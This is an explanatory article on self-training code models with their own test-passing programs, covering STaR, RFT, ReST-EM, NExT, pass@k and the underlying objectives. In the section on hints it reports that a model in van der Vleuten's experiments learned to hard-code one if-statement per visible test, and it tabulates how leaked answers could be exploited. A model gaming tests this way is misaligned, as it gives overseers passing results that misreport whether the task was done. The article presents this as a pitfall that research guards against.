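# Self-training of code models on their own test-passing programs

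## What it means to train a code model on its own passing programs

A code model is a language model that writes source code meant to carry out a task described in plain English. Developers first train it on very large collections of existing text and code. They usually want to train it further on tasks paired with good solutions, but paying people to write those solutions is expensive. In self-training, the model writes many programs for each task, a computer runs each program against a set of tests, and the programs that pass become new training examples. The developers can then repeat the cycle with the improved model.

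Programming suits this method better than most kinds of writing because testing a program takes little effort and needs no human judge. However, the result is only as reliable as the tests.

### One problem and eight programs

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the second-largest distinct value. The task comes with three unit tests, each of which runs the program on a given input and compares the result with the expected one. The list [1, 2, 3] should give 2, [4, 4, 1] should give 1, and [10, 7] should give 7.

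The model writes eight programs. Three sort the list and return the second-to-last item, so they wrongly return 4 on [4, 4, 1]. One returns the largest value, and one is missing a closing bracket and does not run. The other three pass every test. One of these removes duplicates before sorting, and another deletes every copy of the largest value and returns the largest of what remains. The last goes through the list once, keeping the two largest values seen so far in two variables that start at zero.

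The test filter keeps a program only if it passes the specified tests. It discards five programs and leaves three passing samples. The developers pair each of the three with the text of the task to make a training example, then fine-tune the model on these examples. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. It adjusts the model's internal numbers so that, given the task, the model assigns a higher probability to the target program. If it works, the model will write programs like these more often, for this task and similar ones. Sampling, filtering and fine-tuning make up one round of the loop.

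The program that starts its variables at zero is wrong because it returns 0 for [-5, -2, -9], when the right answer is -5. None of the three tests contains a negative number, so the filter keeps the program, and fine-tuning treats it the same as the two correct ones. A wrong program that passes the tests is a false positive. A false negative is a correct program that the tests reject, for instance because they accept only one output order where the task allows several.

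### Sampling, temperature and kinds of test

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities, which is why the same task can yield eight different programs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If the only two candidate tokens have scores 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives one program per task.

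In one realistic set-up, *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) sampled 64 programs per programming problem at temperature 0.7, choosing each token from the 40 most probable. It added at most ten passing programs per problem to the training set, because easy problems would otherwise have crowded out the hard ones.

Unit tests can be public or hidden. Public tests are visible to the model, usually as worked examples in the task description. Hidden tests are withheld from the model while it writes, so its program cannot simply reproduce the expected answers, but a training loop may still use them to filter programs. In *Dr. Boot* (2023), van der Vleuten's master's thesis on this kind of training, hidden tests determine whether a program counts as a solution during training, while the model has only an example test at the time of use. Researchers need a separate set of problems,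 not used in the training loop, to measure whether training helped.

### Measuring success with pass@k

The pass rate of a problem is the probability that one sample from the model passes its tests. In the example above the best guess is 3/8, or 0.375. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k samples passes. Van der Vleuten traces the measure to Kulal and colleagues (2019), who generated k programs per problem and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed. That count can vary a good deal from one run to the next. Chen and colleagues at OpenAI therefore proposed, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), to draw a larger number n of samples, count the c that pass, and compute

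pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for each problem, then average over problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples in which every sample fails. With eight samples, three passes and k = 2, there are 28 possible pairs, of which 10 contain only failures. Pass@2 is then 1 − 10/28, or about 0.64.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages to the true value. If p is the true pass rate, any particular group of k independent samples fails completely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected share of failing groups is also (1 − p)^k. Putting the measured pass rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 0.61 for the pair above, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that this shortcut consistently gives values that are too low. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), a paper on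 code generation in several programming languages, still uses the unbiased estimator unchanged. Comparing scores from different papers requires some care. Van der Vleuten points out that at least one later paper appears to use the older definition, and that papers also differ in whether they decode greedily or sample, and at what settings.

The choice of k matters when a paper reports pass@k for self-training. Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight tries before training and in six of eight afterwards. Its pass@1 on that problem has risen sixfold, but its pass@100 was practically 1 both before and after. A gain in pass@1 can come entirely from the model more reliably solving problems it could already solve sometimes.

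### Where the method comes from

The loop is older than language models that write code. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) applied a version they called expert iteration to the board game Hex. A slow "expert" chooses moves for a set of positions by searching through thousands of simulated games before each move. A fast neural network, the "apprentice", learns to imitate those choices and then guides the search, which finds better moves for the next network to imitate. Their final player beat MoHex 1.0, then the most recent publicly released champion program. Self-training of code models replaces the search with writing many programs and running the tests.

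Researchers in semantic parsing, the translation of questions into formal queries that a computer can execute, developed a similar method. They had questions with known answers but no queries to learn from, so they let a model search for queries that returned the right answer and trained it on those queries. Singh and colleagues consider this work, including a 2016 system by Liang and colleagues, related to their own method.

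Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the loop to large language models in *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner) and named expert iteration as an inspiration. The model writes out its reasoning, called a rationale, before its answer, and the loop keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer. When the model gets a question wrong, STaR gives it the correct answer and asks for reasoning that leads there, a step called rationalization. The experiments covered addition, commonsense questions and school mathematics but not programming, so any support they offer for self-training on code is by analogy.

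*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) applied a self-training loop to code and had the model invent the problems too. Each problem was a programming puzzle, a short function that checks an answer, such as whether a number plus 50,000 equals 174,653. A solution is a program whose output the function accepts. The check is part of the problem, so nobody has to write separate tests. Open models from the GPT-Neo family generated puzzles modelled on a small human-written set, made 128 attempts at each, and learned from the solutions that a Python interpreter confirmed. The loop ran for two rounds, with 25,000 puzzle-solution pairs from each model in the first and a million in the second.

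Much of the field's vocabulary comes from three methods published in 2023. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) called a single round of the loop rejection-sampling fine-tuning, or RFT. In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) worked on machine translation, where outputs can't be tested as right or wrong. They filtered outputs using a learned scoring model and a threshold that rises from one training step to the next. Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for tasks where each output can be marked right or wrong. They called the result ReST-EM, after expectation-maximization, the statistical procedure they derived it from.

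| Method | How it picks outputs | What it keeps | Rounds | Each round fine-tunes | Rationalization | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR (Zelikman and colleagues) | Greedy, one per problem | Correct final answer | Many | The original model | Yes | Arithmetic, commonsense questions, school maths |
| RFT (Yuan and colleagues) | Sampled, up to 100 per problem | Correct answer and correct calculations | One | The original model | No | School maths |
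| ReST (Gulcehre and colleagues) | Sampled | Learned score above a rising threshold | One or two | The latest fine-tuned model | No | Machine translation |
| ReST-EM (Singh and colleagues) | Sampled, 32 or 64 per problem | Correct answer, or all tests passed | Several | The original model | No | Competition maths, programming |

"The original model" in the table means the model before any round of the loop. In RFT, the samples come from a copy of that model that Yuan and colleagues had already fine-tuned on human-written solutions. They add the copy's correct outputs to those solutions and train the original model on the mixture. ReST also keeps its original human data in the mix, while ReST-EM leaves such data out. *ReST-RL* (2025), a later variant tested mainly on coding, uses the filter only to choose promising partial solutions. It then applies reinforcement learning to fresh continuations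 of them instead of imitating the accepted ones.

### Self-training and distillation

Distillation trains a model, called the student, on the outputs of a different, usually stronger, model, called the teacher. The steps are almost the same as in self-training: a model writes many programs, tests filter out the failures, and the programs that pass are used for fine-tuning. But in distillation the student also learns things from the teacher that it did not already know, while in self-training the model writes the programs itself and the only new information is which ones passed. A gain from distillation is therefore weak evidence of how far a model can improve using only its own samples and a set of tests.

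Haluptzok and colleagues compared self-training with training on a stronger model's programs under nearly equal conditions. They fine-tuned the same 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model on a million interpreter-checked pairs of puzzles and solutions, and varied which model had written the pairs. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 7.5% of the test puzzles within 100 attempts. Fine-tuning on its own pairs raised this to 20.6%, and fine-tuning on pairs from OpenAI's stronger Codex model raised it to 38.2%. Quoting the 38.2% as a self-training result would more than double the gain. In the training set that the paper labels "Human", people wrote the puzzles but Codex wrote the solutions.

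The two are harder to separate in RFT. Yuan and colleagues report that LLaMA-7B, a small open model, answered 35.9% of a set of school maths problems after ordinary fine-tuning and 41.7% after RFT on its own samples. Their headline figure of 49.3% comes from pooling the samples of several models, some of them larger. The pool also held more distinct solutions per problem, which they say drives the improvement, so the extra 7.6 points probably come partly from distillation and partly from variety. Singh and colleagues similarly found that, in mathematics, a smaller PaLM 2 model learned more from a larger one's solutions than from its own. They suggest this is probably because the larger model had solved more of the training problems.

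A method's name does not reliably indicate whether a model was trained on its own programs. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) uses "rejection fine-tuning", with the same abbreviation RFT, for a procedure in which a teacher such as GPT-4 writes the responses. Dr. Boot is only partly self-training, since it uses the known correct program whenever the model's own attempts fail. Readers can tell whether a published result involves self-training by checking which model wrote the training programs.

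### The benchmarks, and the age of the evidence

Five sets of problems supply most of the scores in this field.

- MBPP, which Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, contains 974 short Python tasks at the level of a beginning programmer, with three tests each.
- HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, contains 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a function to complete and hidden tests.
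- APPS contains 10,000 problems from programming websites, from introductory exercises to competition level, half of them for training. *Large Language Models for Code Summarization* (2024) gives an average of 21.2 tests per problem.
- LiveCodeBench collects contest problems with their publication dates, so that evaluators can restrict a test to problems that appeared after a model's training data ends.
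- SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The model must edit the project's code so that the project's own tests pass.

Success rates on HumanEval have risen from single digits to over 95%, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). STaR, the puzzle experiments, RFT and ReST-EM used models from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are out of date. These experiments can still show what changes when researchers alter one part of the loop and leave the rest alone, but not how much a current model would gain, because it already passes nearly all of the easier problems that the older models often failed.

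## The training objective: what fine-tuning on passing samples does

The probability that a language model assigns to a program y, given a problem x, is the product of the probabilities of the program's tokens, each conditional on the problem and the preceding tokens. The loop uses supervised fine-tuning, which raises this probability by adjusting the model's parameters θ to lower the loss −log p_θ(y|x), where log is the natural logarithm. A three-token program whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02. The loss would be zero if the model wrote exactly that program every time. The formula does not include test results, which affect training only by determining which programs enter the training set. What the loop optimizes therefore depends on the mix of programs that pass the tests.

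### The filtered distribution

Let p(y|x) be the probability that the sampling model writes program y for problem x. Let r(x,y), the reward, be 1 if the program passes the tests and 0 if it fails. If the model writes a great many programs and the filter discards the failures, the share of each program among the survivors is

q(y|x) = r(x,y) p(y|x) / P(x), where P(x) = Σ r(x,y) p(y|x).

The sum runs over all possible programs, so P(x) is the pass rate. The formula is Bayes' rule, so q is the probability that the model wrote y, given that its program passed.

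Suppose the model writes program A with probability 0.15 and program B with probability 0.10, and both pass. All its other programs fail, so the pass rate is 0.25. Dividing each passing program's probability by the pass rate gives A a share of 0.6 and B a share of 0.4 among passing samples.

Fine-tuning on the survivors minimizes the average of −log p_θ(y|x) over q, which is lowest when the model's own distribution equals q. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, describe STaR, ReST and ReST-EM in these terms. A model that fitted q perfectly would write A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, and would always pass this problem's tests. Actual training falls well short of this fit because the survivors are a small sample and the model uses the same weights for every other problem.

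Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that a perfect fit never lowers the success rate. He also shows that the relative gain in success rate equals the amount by which the model changes, measured by the chi-squared divergence. This divergence is the average, over the old model's outputs, of the squared relative change in probability. In the example, the probabilities of A and B quadruple, a relative change of 3, and the probabilities of the failures fall to zero, a relative change of −1. The average is 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 1 = 3, which matches the relative gain in the pass rate as it rises from 0.25 to 1.

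Russo's result also applies token by token. If two equally likely opening lines lead to a passing program 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, a perfect fit moves their probabilities only to 0.495 and 0.505. Most of the learning therefore happens at tokens that determine whether the program passes. The guarantee here covers passing the tests, since that is what the filter checks.

### Consequences for what the model can learn

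A was one and a half times as probable as B before the update, and it still is afterwards. The objective doesn't measure clarity or speed, so this holds even if B is much harder to read than A or takes a hundred times as long to run. If B is a false positive, like the program in the earlier example that started its variables at zero, its probability still rises from 0.10 to 0.40, the same fourfold increase as for the correct program.

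Repeating the update does not change this if the tests always give the same verdict. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give a formula for exact repeated updates. Applied to whole programs, it makes a program's probability after k rounds proportional to its initial probability times its chance of success raised to the power k. For programs that always pass, the second factor is always 1, so the ratios between their probabilities stay the same. If the tests were unreliable and A passed only 80% of the time while B always passed, the ratio of A to B would fall from 1.5 to 1.2 after one round and to 0.96 after two. Brun and Sun prove that the process converges to the best behaviour available among the actions the initial model takes with nonzero probability, since the updates cannot raise a probability of zero.

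A problem for which no sample passes adds nothing to the training set, even if the model could have solved it with more attempts. With 64 samples, a problem with a pass rate of 5% has about a 4% chance of yielding no passing program, but at a pass rate of 1% the chance is 53%. The problems the model has most to learn from are therefore the most likely to drop out. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out that a more sophisticated algorithm can't help if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, because there is then nothing to fine-tune on.

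The formulas so far treat each problem separately, and a lookup table with one passing program per problem would achieve a perfect pass rate on the training problems. Any gain on new problems must come from the model using the same parameters for every problem. If training makes the model more likely to remove duplicates before sorting in a problem where that helps, the model may also do so more often in similar problems. The objective does not determine how far such coding patterns carry over or whether they are good.

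### The expectation-maximization reading

Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM from a different starting point. Their target is log P_θ(x), the logarithm of the pass rate. Calculating it directly would require a sum over every possible program. Expectation-maximization deals with problems that have an unobserved quantity, in this case which of the many possible passing programs the model should write. It replaces the intractable sum with a lower bound that is easier to raise. For any distribution q over passing programs,

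log P_θ(x) = log Σ q(y|x) · [p_θ(y|x) / q(y|x)] ≥ Σ q(y|x) log [p_θ(y|x) / q(y|x)],

where both sums run over the passing programs. The equality only multiplies and divides by q. The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

The expectation step holds the model fixed and maximizes the bound over q. The best q is the filtered distribution, for which the bound equals log P. In the example, log P is log 0.25, or −1.386. Splitting q evenly between A and B gives a bound of −1.407, while the filtered distribution's shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give −1.386. In practice, there is no need to calculate these shares, because sampling programs and discarding the failures produces draws from the best q.

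The maximization step holds q fixed and changes the model to raise the bound. Only one term of the bound, Σ q(y|x) log p_θ(y|x), depends on θ, and raising it is the same as lowering the fine-tuning loss on the passing samples. The new log pass rate is at least the new bound, and the old bound equaled the old log pass rate. So if the step raises the bound, averaged over the training problems, it also raises the average log pass rate.

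Real training meets the conditions of this guarantee only roughly. The guarantee assumes the exact q, but a real run has at most a few dozen passing programs per problem. It also assumes that the new model fits q at least as well as the model that wrote the samples. ReST-EM starts each fine-tuning run from the base model, so a run that stops early could fail to meet this second condition.

A second derivation bounds the pass rate itself instead of its logarithm. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), following Qin and Springenberg, uses the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is the ratio of a program's new probability to its old one. The new pass rate is then at least P(x) times (1 + the average of log u over q), and fine-tuning on the passing samples raises that average. Before training, every u is 1 and the bound is exact. After a perfect fit in the example, u is 4 for both passing programs,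 so the bound is 0.25 × (1 + log 4), or about 0.60, while the true pass rate is 1. The fine-tuning loss therefore tracks the pass rate closely when the model is near the sampling model, but less well as training moves it away.

### The first step is a policy-gradient step

Reinforcement learning aims to raise the expected reward, and with a 0/1 reward the expected reward is the pass rate. Policy-gradient methods estimate from samples the direction in which to change θ so that the expected reward rises fastest. Mathematicians call this direction the gradient and write it ∇. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, is the simplest of these methods. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient of the pass rate is

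∇P(x) = Σ r(x,y) ∇p(y|x) = Σ p(y|x) r(x,y) ∇log p(y|x).

The last expression is an average over the model's own samples, so it can be estimated by drawing N programs, adding up ∇log p for the ones that pass, and dividing by N. Failures count as zero. Fine-tuning on the passing programs from the same batch adds up the same terms, so for one problem its first step has the same direction as a REINFORCE step. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) presents fine-tuning on correctness-filtered samples as a special case of policy gradient.

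For the A and B example, suppose a toy model has one adjustable score for A, one for B and one for all the failures, and converts scores into probabilities as described earlier for tokens. The fine-tuning gradient for each score is then q − p, which is +0.45 for A, +0.30 for B and −0.75 for the failures. The REINFORCE gradient is a quarter of that because it is not divided by the pass rate. Both steps lower the failures' score, even though no failing program contributed to either step, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

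For the same reason, the average first step is the same whether or not the algorithm subtracts a baseline, a fixed amount taken off every reward so that failures count as negative. Baselines reduce the noise in the estimate. The equivalence ends after the first step because the samples then come from an older version of the model than the one being trained.

With more than one problem, the missing division changes how much each problem counts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that dividing the sum by all N samples gives the gradient of the pass rate P, while dividing it by the K passing samples approximates the gradient of log P, which is larger by a factor of 1/P. This gives a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 a weight of 2 and one with a pass rate of 0.05 a weight of 20, while REINFORCE gives both a weight of 1. The approximation improves with more samples, because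 with few samples hard problems often have no passing program to average over.

ReST-EM falls between the two. Its expectation-maximization derivation divides by the pass rate, but Singh and colleagues' training formula omits this division and sums over all passing samples. Problems would then count in proportion to how often the model already solves them. The cap of ten programs per problem partly reverses this. With 64 samples per problem, those with a pass rate above about 10/64, or 16%, contribute roughly ten programs each, so they get about equal weight, as under the log objective. Harder problems still count in proportion to their pass rate.

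Researchers disagree about whether the logarithm of the pass rate is a better objective than the pass rate itself. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* treats the logarithm as the principled choice because maximum likelihood is the standard objective when a model can learn directly from right answers. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any rescaling to the plain pass rate. They note that the log objective is an ordinary likelihood only when a question has a single correct answer, which is almost never true of a programming problem. They also note that a model flexible enough to solve every problem would reach the same optimum under either objective. A model with limited capacity and a limited training budget won't reach that optimum, so the weights an objective gives to problems determine which ones the model improves on first.

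### What the loop gives up against online reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning draws new samples from the current model after every small update. Singh and colleagues separated sampling from training because continual sampling takes a lot of compute with very large models. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared the two approaches on a counting task, and refreshed the sampling model 300 times in the online runs but only three times in the runs that separated sampling from training.

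The samples become outdated as the model changes during fine-tuning, until new ones are drawn. Halfway through a run, the model may have started to make a new kind of mistake that no test has checked, because it wasn't making that mistake when it wrote the training programs. It may also have found a better approach that the training set doesn't include. Training on the fixed set keeps pulling the model towards what its earlier version did when it succeeded. Le Roux and colleagues say that training only on successes gives the model an incentive to stay close to the distribution that produced the samples, which limits progress until the next round of sampling.

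The loop also throws away what the failures could have taught. An early reinforcement-learning system for code, which Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) presented in *CodeRL*, used four rewards:

| Outcome | CodeRL's reward | 0/1 filter |
|---|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 | Discard |
| It crashes when run on the tests | −0.6 | Discard |
| It runs but fails a test | −0.3 | Discard |
| It passes every test | +1.0 | Keep |

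CodeRL then subtracts the reward of the model's greedy-decoded program. If that program crashes, a sample that runs but gives a wrong answer has a net reward of −0.3 − (−0.6) = +0.3, so training makes it more probable. The model can therefore learn from problems it has never solved, which a 0/1 filter leaves out. The drawback is that CodeRL can, by design, reinforce wrong programs if they are less wrong than the greedy one.

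Le Roux and colleagues explain why adding failures to a stored training set with a minus sign goes wrong. The objective then rewards the model for making −log p_θ of each stored failure as large as possible, and this quantity has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the failure's probability is 0.01 and 13.8 when the probability is one in a million, so training can keep lowering the probability of the same failure indefinitely and damage the model. Online training mostly avoids the problem because it rarely samples programs that have become improbable.

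Training on failed samples can be unstable because its loss has no lower bound. One remedy is to reduce the weight of each stored failure as its probability under the current model falls, but this was tested on mathematics problems, not on code. Fine-tuning only on passing samples avoids the instability because its loss can't fall below zero, which is a practical reason to accept losing the information in the failures.

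### ReST-EM's procedure on programming problems

Singh and colleagues trained on the introductory part of APPS, which has 2,342 training problems. One round of ReST-EM goes as follows.

1. The current model, which in the first round is the base model, receives a few worked examples and a problem, and writes 64 programs at temperature 0.7, choosing among the top 40 tokens.
2. The problem's tests mark each program 1 or 0, and the programs marked 0 drop out.
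3. For each problem, at most ten of the remaining programs go into the training set.
4. The developers take the base model again and fine-tune it on this set, for as long as the pass rate on a separate validation set keeps improving.
5. The fine-tuned model writes the programs for the next round.

A full round involves about 150,000 programs, of which at most 23,420 can end up in the training set. The prompt during fine-tuning contains the same worked examples and problem text as during sampling, but the loss covers only the tokens of the program. The model therefore learns to write the solution given the problem and is not trained to predict the problem text.

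The sampling settings make the theory above approximate. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely tokens, and tokens outside the top 40 are never sampled. The passing samples therefore come from a sharpened version of the model, and fine-tuning on them pushes the model towards its own most probable choices as well as towards programs that pass. A REINFORCE step on the unsharpened model would not include the push towards probable choices.

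Because step 4 restarts from the base model, only the training set carries over from one round to the next. The original ReST keeps training the latest model, so changes to the weights accumulate. Singh and colleagues restart to limit this drift, and they compared the two options using PaLM 2-S*, one of the smaller models in their experiments. Both did about equally well on APPS, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, which was not used in training. The comparison covers a single model from 2023, so it supports restarting as a sensible default more than as a general rule.

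## Getting a passing program for hard problems: sampling, hints and repair

The loop can learn from a problem only if at least one sample passes. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance that this happens in N samples is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The loop's coverage is the average of this chance over the training problems, which is the expected share of problems it can learn from. It equals pass@k with k = N. Coverage falls quickly for hard problems.

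| Pass rate p | Chance of a passing sample in 64 | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96% | 59 |
| 1% | 47% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 29,956 |

The last column is roughly 3/p, so a tenfold drop in the pass rate requires about ten times as many samples. Drawing 2,995 samples for each of the 2,342 introductory APPS problems would take about 7 million programs, compared with 150,000 in one round of ReST-EM. Many of those programs would be for problems the model had already solved many times.

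Sampling only for tasks the model rarely solves takes less compute. *NExT* (Ni, Allamanis and colleagues, 2024), a self-training method for repairing buggy programs, first measures the base model's pass rate on every training task and drops the tasks above 10%. It then draws 96 samples for each remaining task in the first round and 32 in later rounds. Ni and colleagues report that concentrating on hard tasks reduced the compute needed for sampling and improved the trained model.

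Even with extra samples, hard problems end up with fewer training examples than easy ones. A lone passing sample for a hard problem is also more likely to be wrong despite passing the tests, because correct programs are so rare. On competition mathematics, Singh and colleagues found that ReST-EM helped at every level of difficulty, but most on questions that the base model answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time. Poor coverage of the hardest training questions could explain the smaller gains on questions below 25%, though other causes are possible.

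### Changing the odds with temperature

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely, which helps if the correct program depends on an unusual choice, but it also makes mistakes more likely everywhere else. Suppose a correct program requires one token that scores 4 points below the top-scoring token, and 100 routine tokens that each score 6 points above the only alternative.

| Temperature | Hard choice right | All 100 routine tokens right | Pass rate | Chance of a pass in 64 samples |
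|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.33% | 98% | 0.32% | 19% |
| 1.0 | 1.8% | 78% | 1.4% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 6.5% | 16% | 1.1% | 49% |
| 2.0 | 12% | 0.8% | 0.09% | 6% |

The best temperature here is between 1.0 and 1.5, but a low temperature would work best for a problem with no hard choice, so any single setting is a compromise across the training set. ReST-EM samples at 0.7 and NExT at 0.8.

STaR decodes greedily, as does Dr. Boot during training, so both have to change the prompt to get a different program. Singh and colleagues describe STaR's rationalization as an alternative to temperature sampling.

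### Search

Expert iteration, as Anthony and colleagues used it for Hex, gets better examples by searching instead of sampling complete outputs blindly. For example, a program that needs three uncommon decisions, each with a probability of 0.1, passes about once in 1,000 samples. If a checker could confirm each decision as the model made it, an average of thirty attempts would be enough, ten for each decision.

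Unit tests only work on finished programs. To judge a half-written one, a search procedure has to complete it several times and count how many completions pass, or use a learned model that predicts success. On a very hard problem nearly every completion fails, so the counts are usually zero for good and bad beginnings alike, and the search has little basis for choosing between them.

Search has worked better in small, specialised languages. Van der Vleuten describes DreamCoder, a 2020 system by Ellis and colleagues. In its "wake" phase, the system searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, using a library of functions it has built up. In its "sleep" phase, it adds new functions to the library and trains a neural network to predict a good program for a given task. The network learns from the tasks solved by search and from tasks the system invents by drawing a program from the library,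 running it and treating its output as the task. The improved network then speeds up the next search. This is expert iteration applied to programs, and none of the training programs has to come from a person.

Van der Vleuten suggests that DreamCoder's functional language probably makes it easier to build reusable pieces, and he sees no clear way to adapt the system to competition problems written in English. Singh and colleagues leave search for future work.

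### Rationalization, step by step

When the model fails a question, STaR gives it the answer. For example, the question might be how many pens remain after someone with three boxes of 12 gives away 7.

1. The model answers without help and gets 43.
2. The loop asks again, this time with the correct answer, 29, in the prompt as a hint.
3. The model writes new reasoning, for instance that 3 × 12 is 36 and 36 − 7 is 29, and then an answer.
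4. The loop keeps the text only if the answer is 29.
5. It removes the hint from the prompt, so that the training example pairs the original question with the new reasoning.
6. It fine-tunes the original model on these examples together with the ones that the model got right unaided.

Step 5 is necessary because users' questions come without answers. It also means the training set contains text the model would rarely or never have written from the prompt it is paired with.

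With hints, the samples come from p(y|x,h), the model's distribution given the problem x and a hint h, instead of p(y|x). The lower bound in the expectation-maximization argument still holds, because it holds for any distribution over passing outputs, but it becomes looser. For the earlier model that writes passing programs A and B, the log of the pass rate is −1.39. If a hint leads it to write B in 90% of passing samples and A in the other 10%, the bound starts at −1.94. Fine-tuning raises the bound, but the pass rate is certain to improve only if the bound rises above −1.39. With unhinted samples, the bound starts at −1.39, so any increase in the bound guarantees a higher pass rate.

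Losing this guarantee matters little for a problem that the model never solves, since the pass rate cannot fall below zero. The more serious limitation is that the argument covers only whether the output passes, not whether the reasoning is sound.

### What the answer is when the task is a program

The answer to a school mathematics problem is a number, and a model given that number still has to do all the reasoning. Several things could count as the answer to a programming problem, and they reveal very different amounts of the solution.

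| Hint | What it gives away | How the model could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | A complete correct program | Copy it |
| Expected outputs | The right results for some inputs | Return those results for those inputs |
| Failing test | One input, with the expected and actual results | Add a special case for that input |
| Execution trace | The variables' values at each step of a failed run | Little to copy, since the run was wrong |

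This kind of exploit occurred in early versions of van der Vleuten's experiments, where he put all three MBPP tests in the prompt and the model learned to write one if-statement per test. He then showed it only the first test and kept the other two for checking. On APPS he found that many of the example tests in the task descriptions were also among the hidden tests, so he removed the examples from the training prompts.

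If the loop removes the hint from the prompt before fine-tuning, as STaR does, the model learns to write the solution from the problem alone. If the hint stays, the model learns to use that kind of information, which is useful only if it is also available when people use the model. Programmers can often get a failing test or a trace by running the code, but they never have a reference solution.

### NExT: reasoning about what a program did

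NExT applies the STaR loop to program repair and keeps the extra information in the prompt. The model receives a task description, a buggy program, some tests and an execution trace. It writes a rationale that explains the bug and suggests a fix, then writes a corrected program.

The trace appears as comments at the ends of the lines of code. Each comment shows the variables that changed when the line ran, with a number for the order of events. For a line in a loop that runs more than three times, the comment gives only the first two states and the last. In this format, 95% of the tasks fit in 2,048 tokens, compared with 60% for an earlier format that lists every executed line.

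Ni and colleagues built repair tasks from wrong programs that language models had written for MBPP problems. They used 10,047 tasks for training and 1,468, from different problems, for evaluation. Only about 30% of the rationales sampled from the base model, PaLM 2-L, explained the bug correctly, and the model mentioned errors that did not appear in the trace. Across six models without further training, asking for a rationale lowered the average fix rate on a second benchmark, HumanEvalFix-Plus, from 56.2% to 48.4%.

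Each round of training has four steps.

1. The current model writes rationales and fixes for the hard tasks. In the first round it also sees three worked examples.
2. The filter keeps a rationale and its fix if the fixed program passes every test, including hidden tests that were not in the prompt.
3. At most three fixes per problem go into the training set.
4. Fine-tuning starts again from the original model.

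After ten rounds, Ni and colleagues chose the round whose model had the highest pass@1 on the evaluation tasks.

| Fix rate on the MBPP repair tasks | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 23.2% | 49.3% | 26.1 |
| pass@5 | 45.7% | 68.1% | 22.4 |
| pass@10 | 54.7% | 73.5% | 18.8 |
| pass@25 | 65.0% | 79.4% | 14.4 |

The gain shrinks as k grows, so part of it comes from more reliably fixing programs that the model could already fix sometimes. But pass@25 also rose by 14 points, so the trained model fixes some programs that the base model usually could not fix in 25 attempts. All of these figures are slightly optimistic because the best round was chosen on the same tasks used to compute the scores.

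GPT-3.5, a model of the same period, reached 42.9% at pass@1 with three worked examples. The experiments in which Ni and colleagues removed parts of the method are more useful now. A version that used no traces in training or testing went from 19.0% to 44.1%, a gain of 25.1 points, which is almost the same as with traces. Traces added about 4 points before training and 5 after it, so nearly all of the improvement came from the self-training loop. Ni and colleagues call traces critical, which seems too strong for this difference, though the version without them was consistently behind on the evaluation tasks.

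Training the model only on fixes, without rationales, left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@10, by a margin that grew over the rounds. Writing an explanation first seems to have kept the fixes more varied, which helps because the loop needs at least one sample to pass.

The results are less consistent on HumanEvalFix-Plus, which was not used in training. It has 164 buggy programs, so each accounts for 0.6 points.

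| Trained version | Pass@1 on HumanEvalFix-Plus |
|---|---|
| Rationales and traces | 42.5% |
| Traces only | 44.5% |
| Rationales only | 38.1% |
| Neither | 31.4% |

The base model scored 32.2% with traces and 30.3% without. (The abstract gives the full method's gain as 14.3 points, but the gain calculated from these scores is 10.3.) Rationales helped the model a good deal when it had no trace but didn't help when it had one. Working through the program in words may partly make up for not seeing what happened when it ran.

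### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Singh and colleagues left rationalization out of ReST-EM. They report that in preliminary experiments it substantially increased the number of solutions that reached the correct answer by incorrect reasoning. They give no figures and do not say whether they saw this in mathematics, programming or both.

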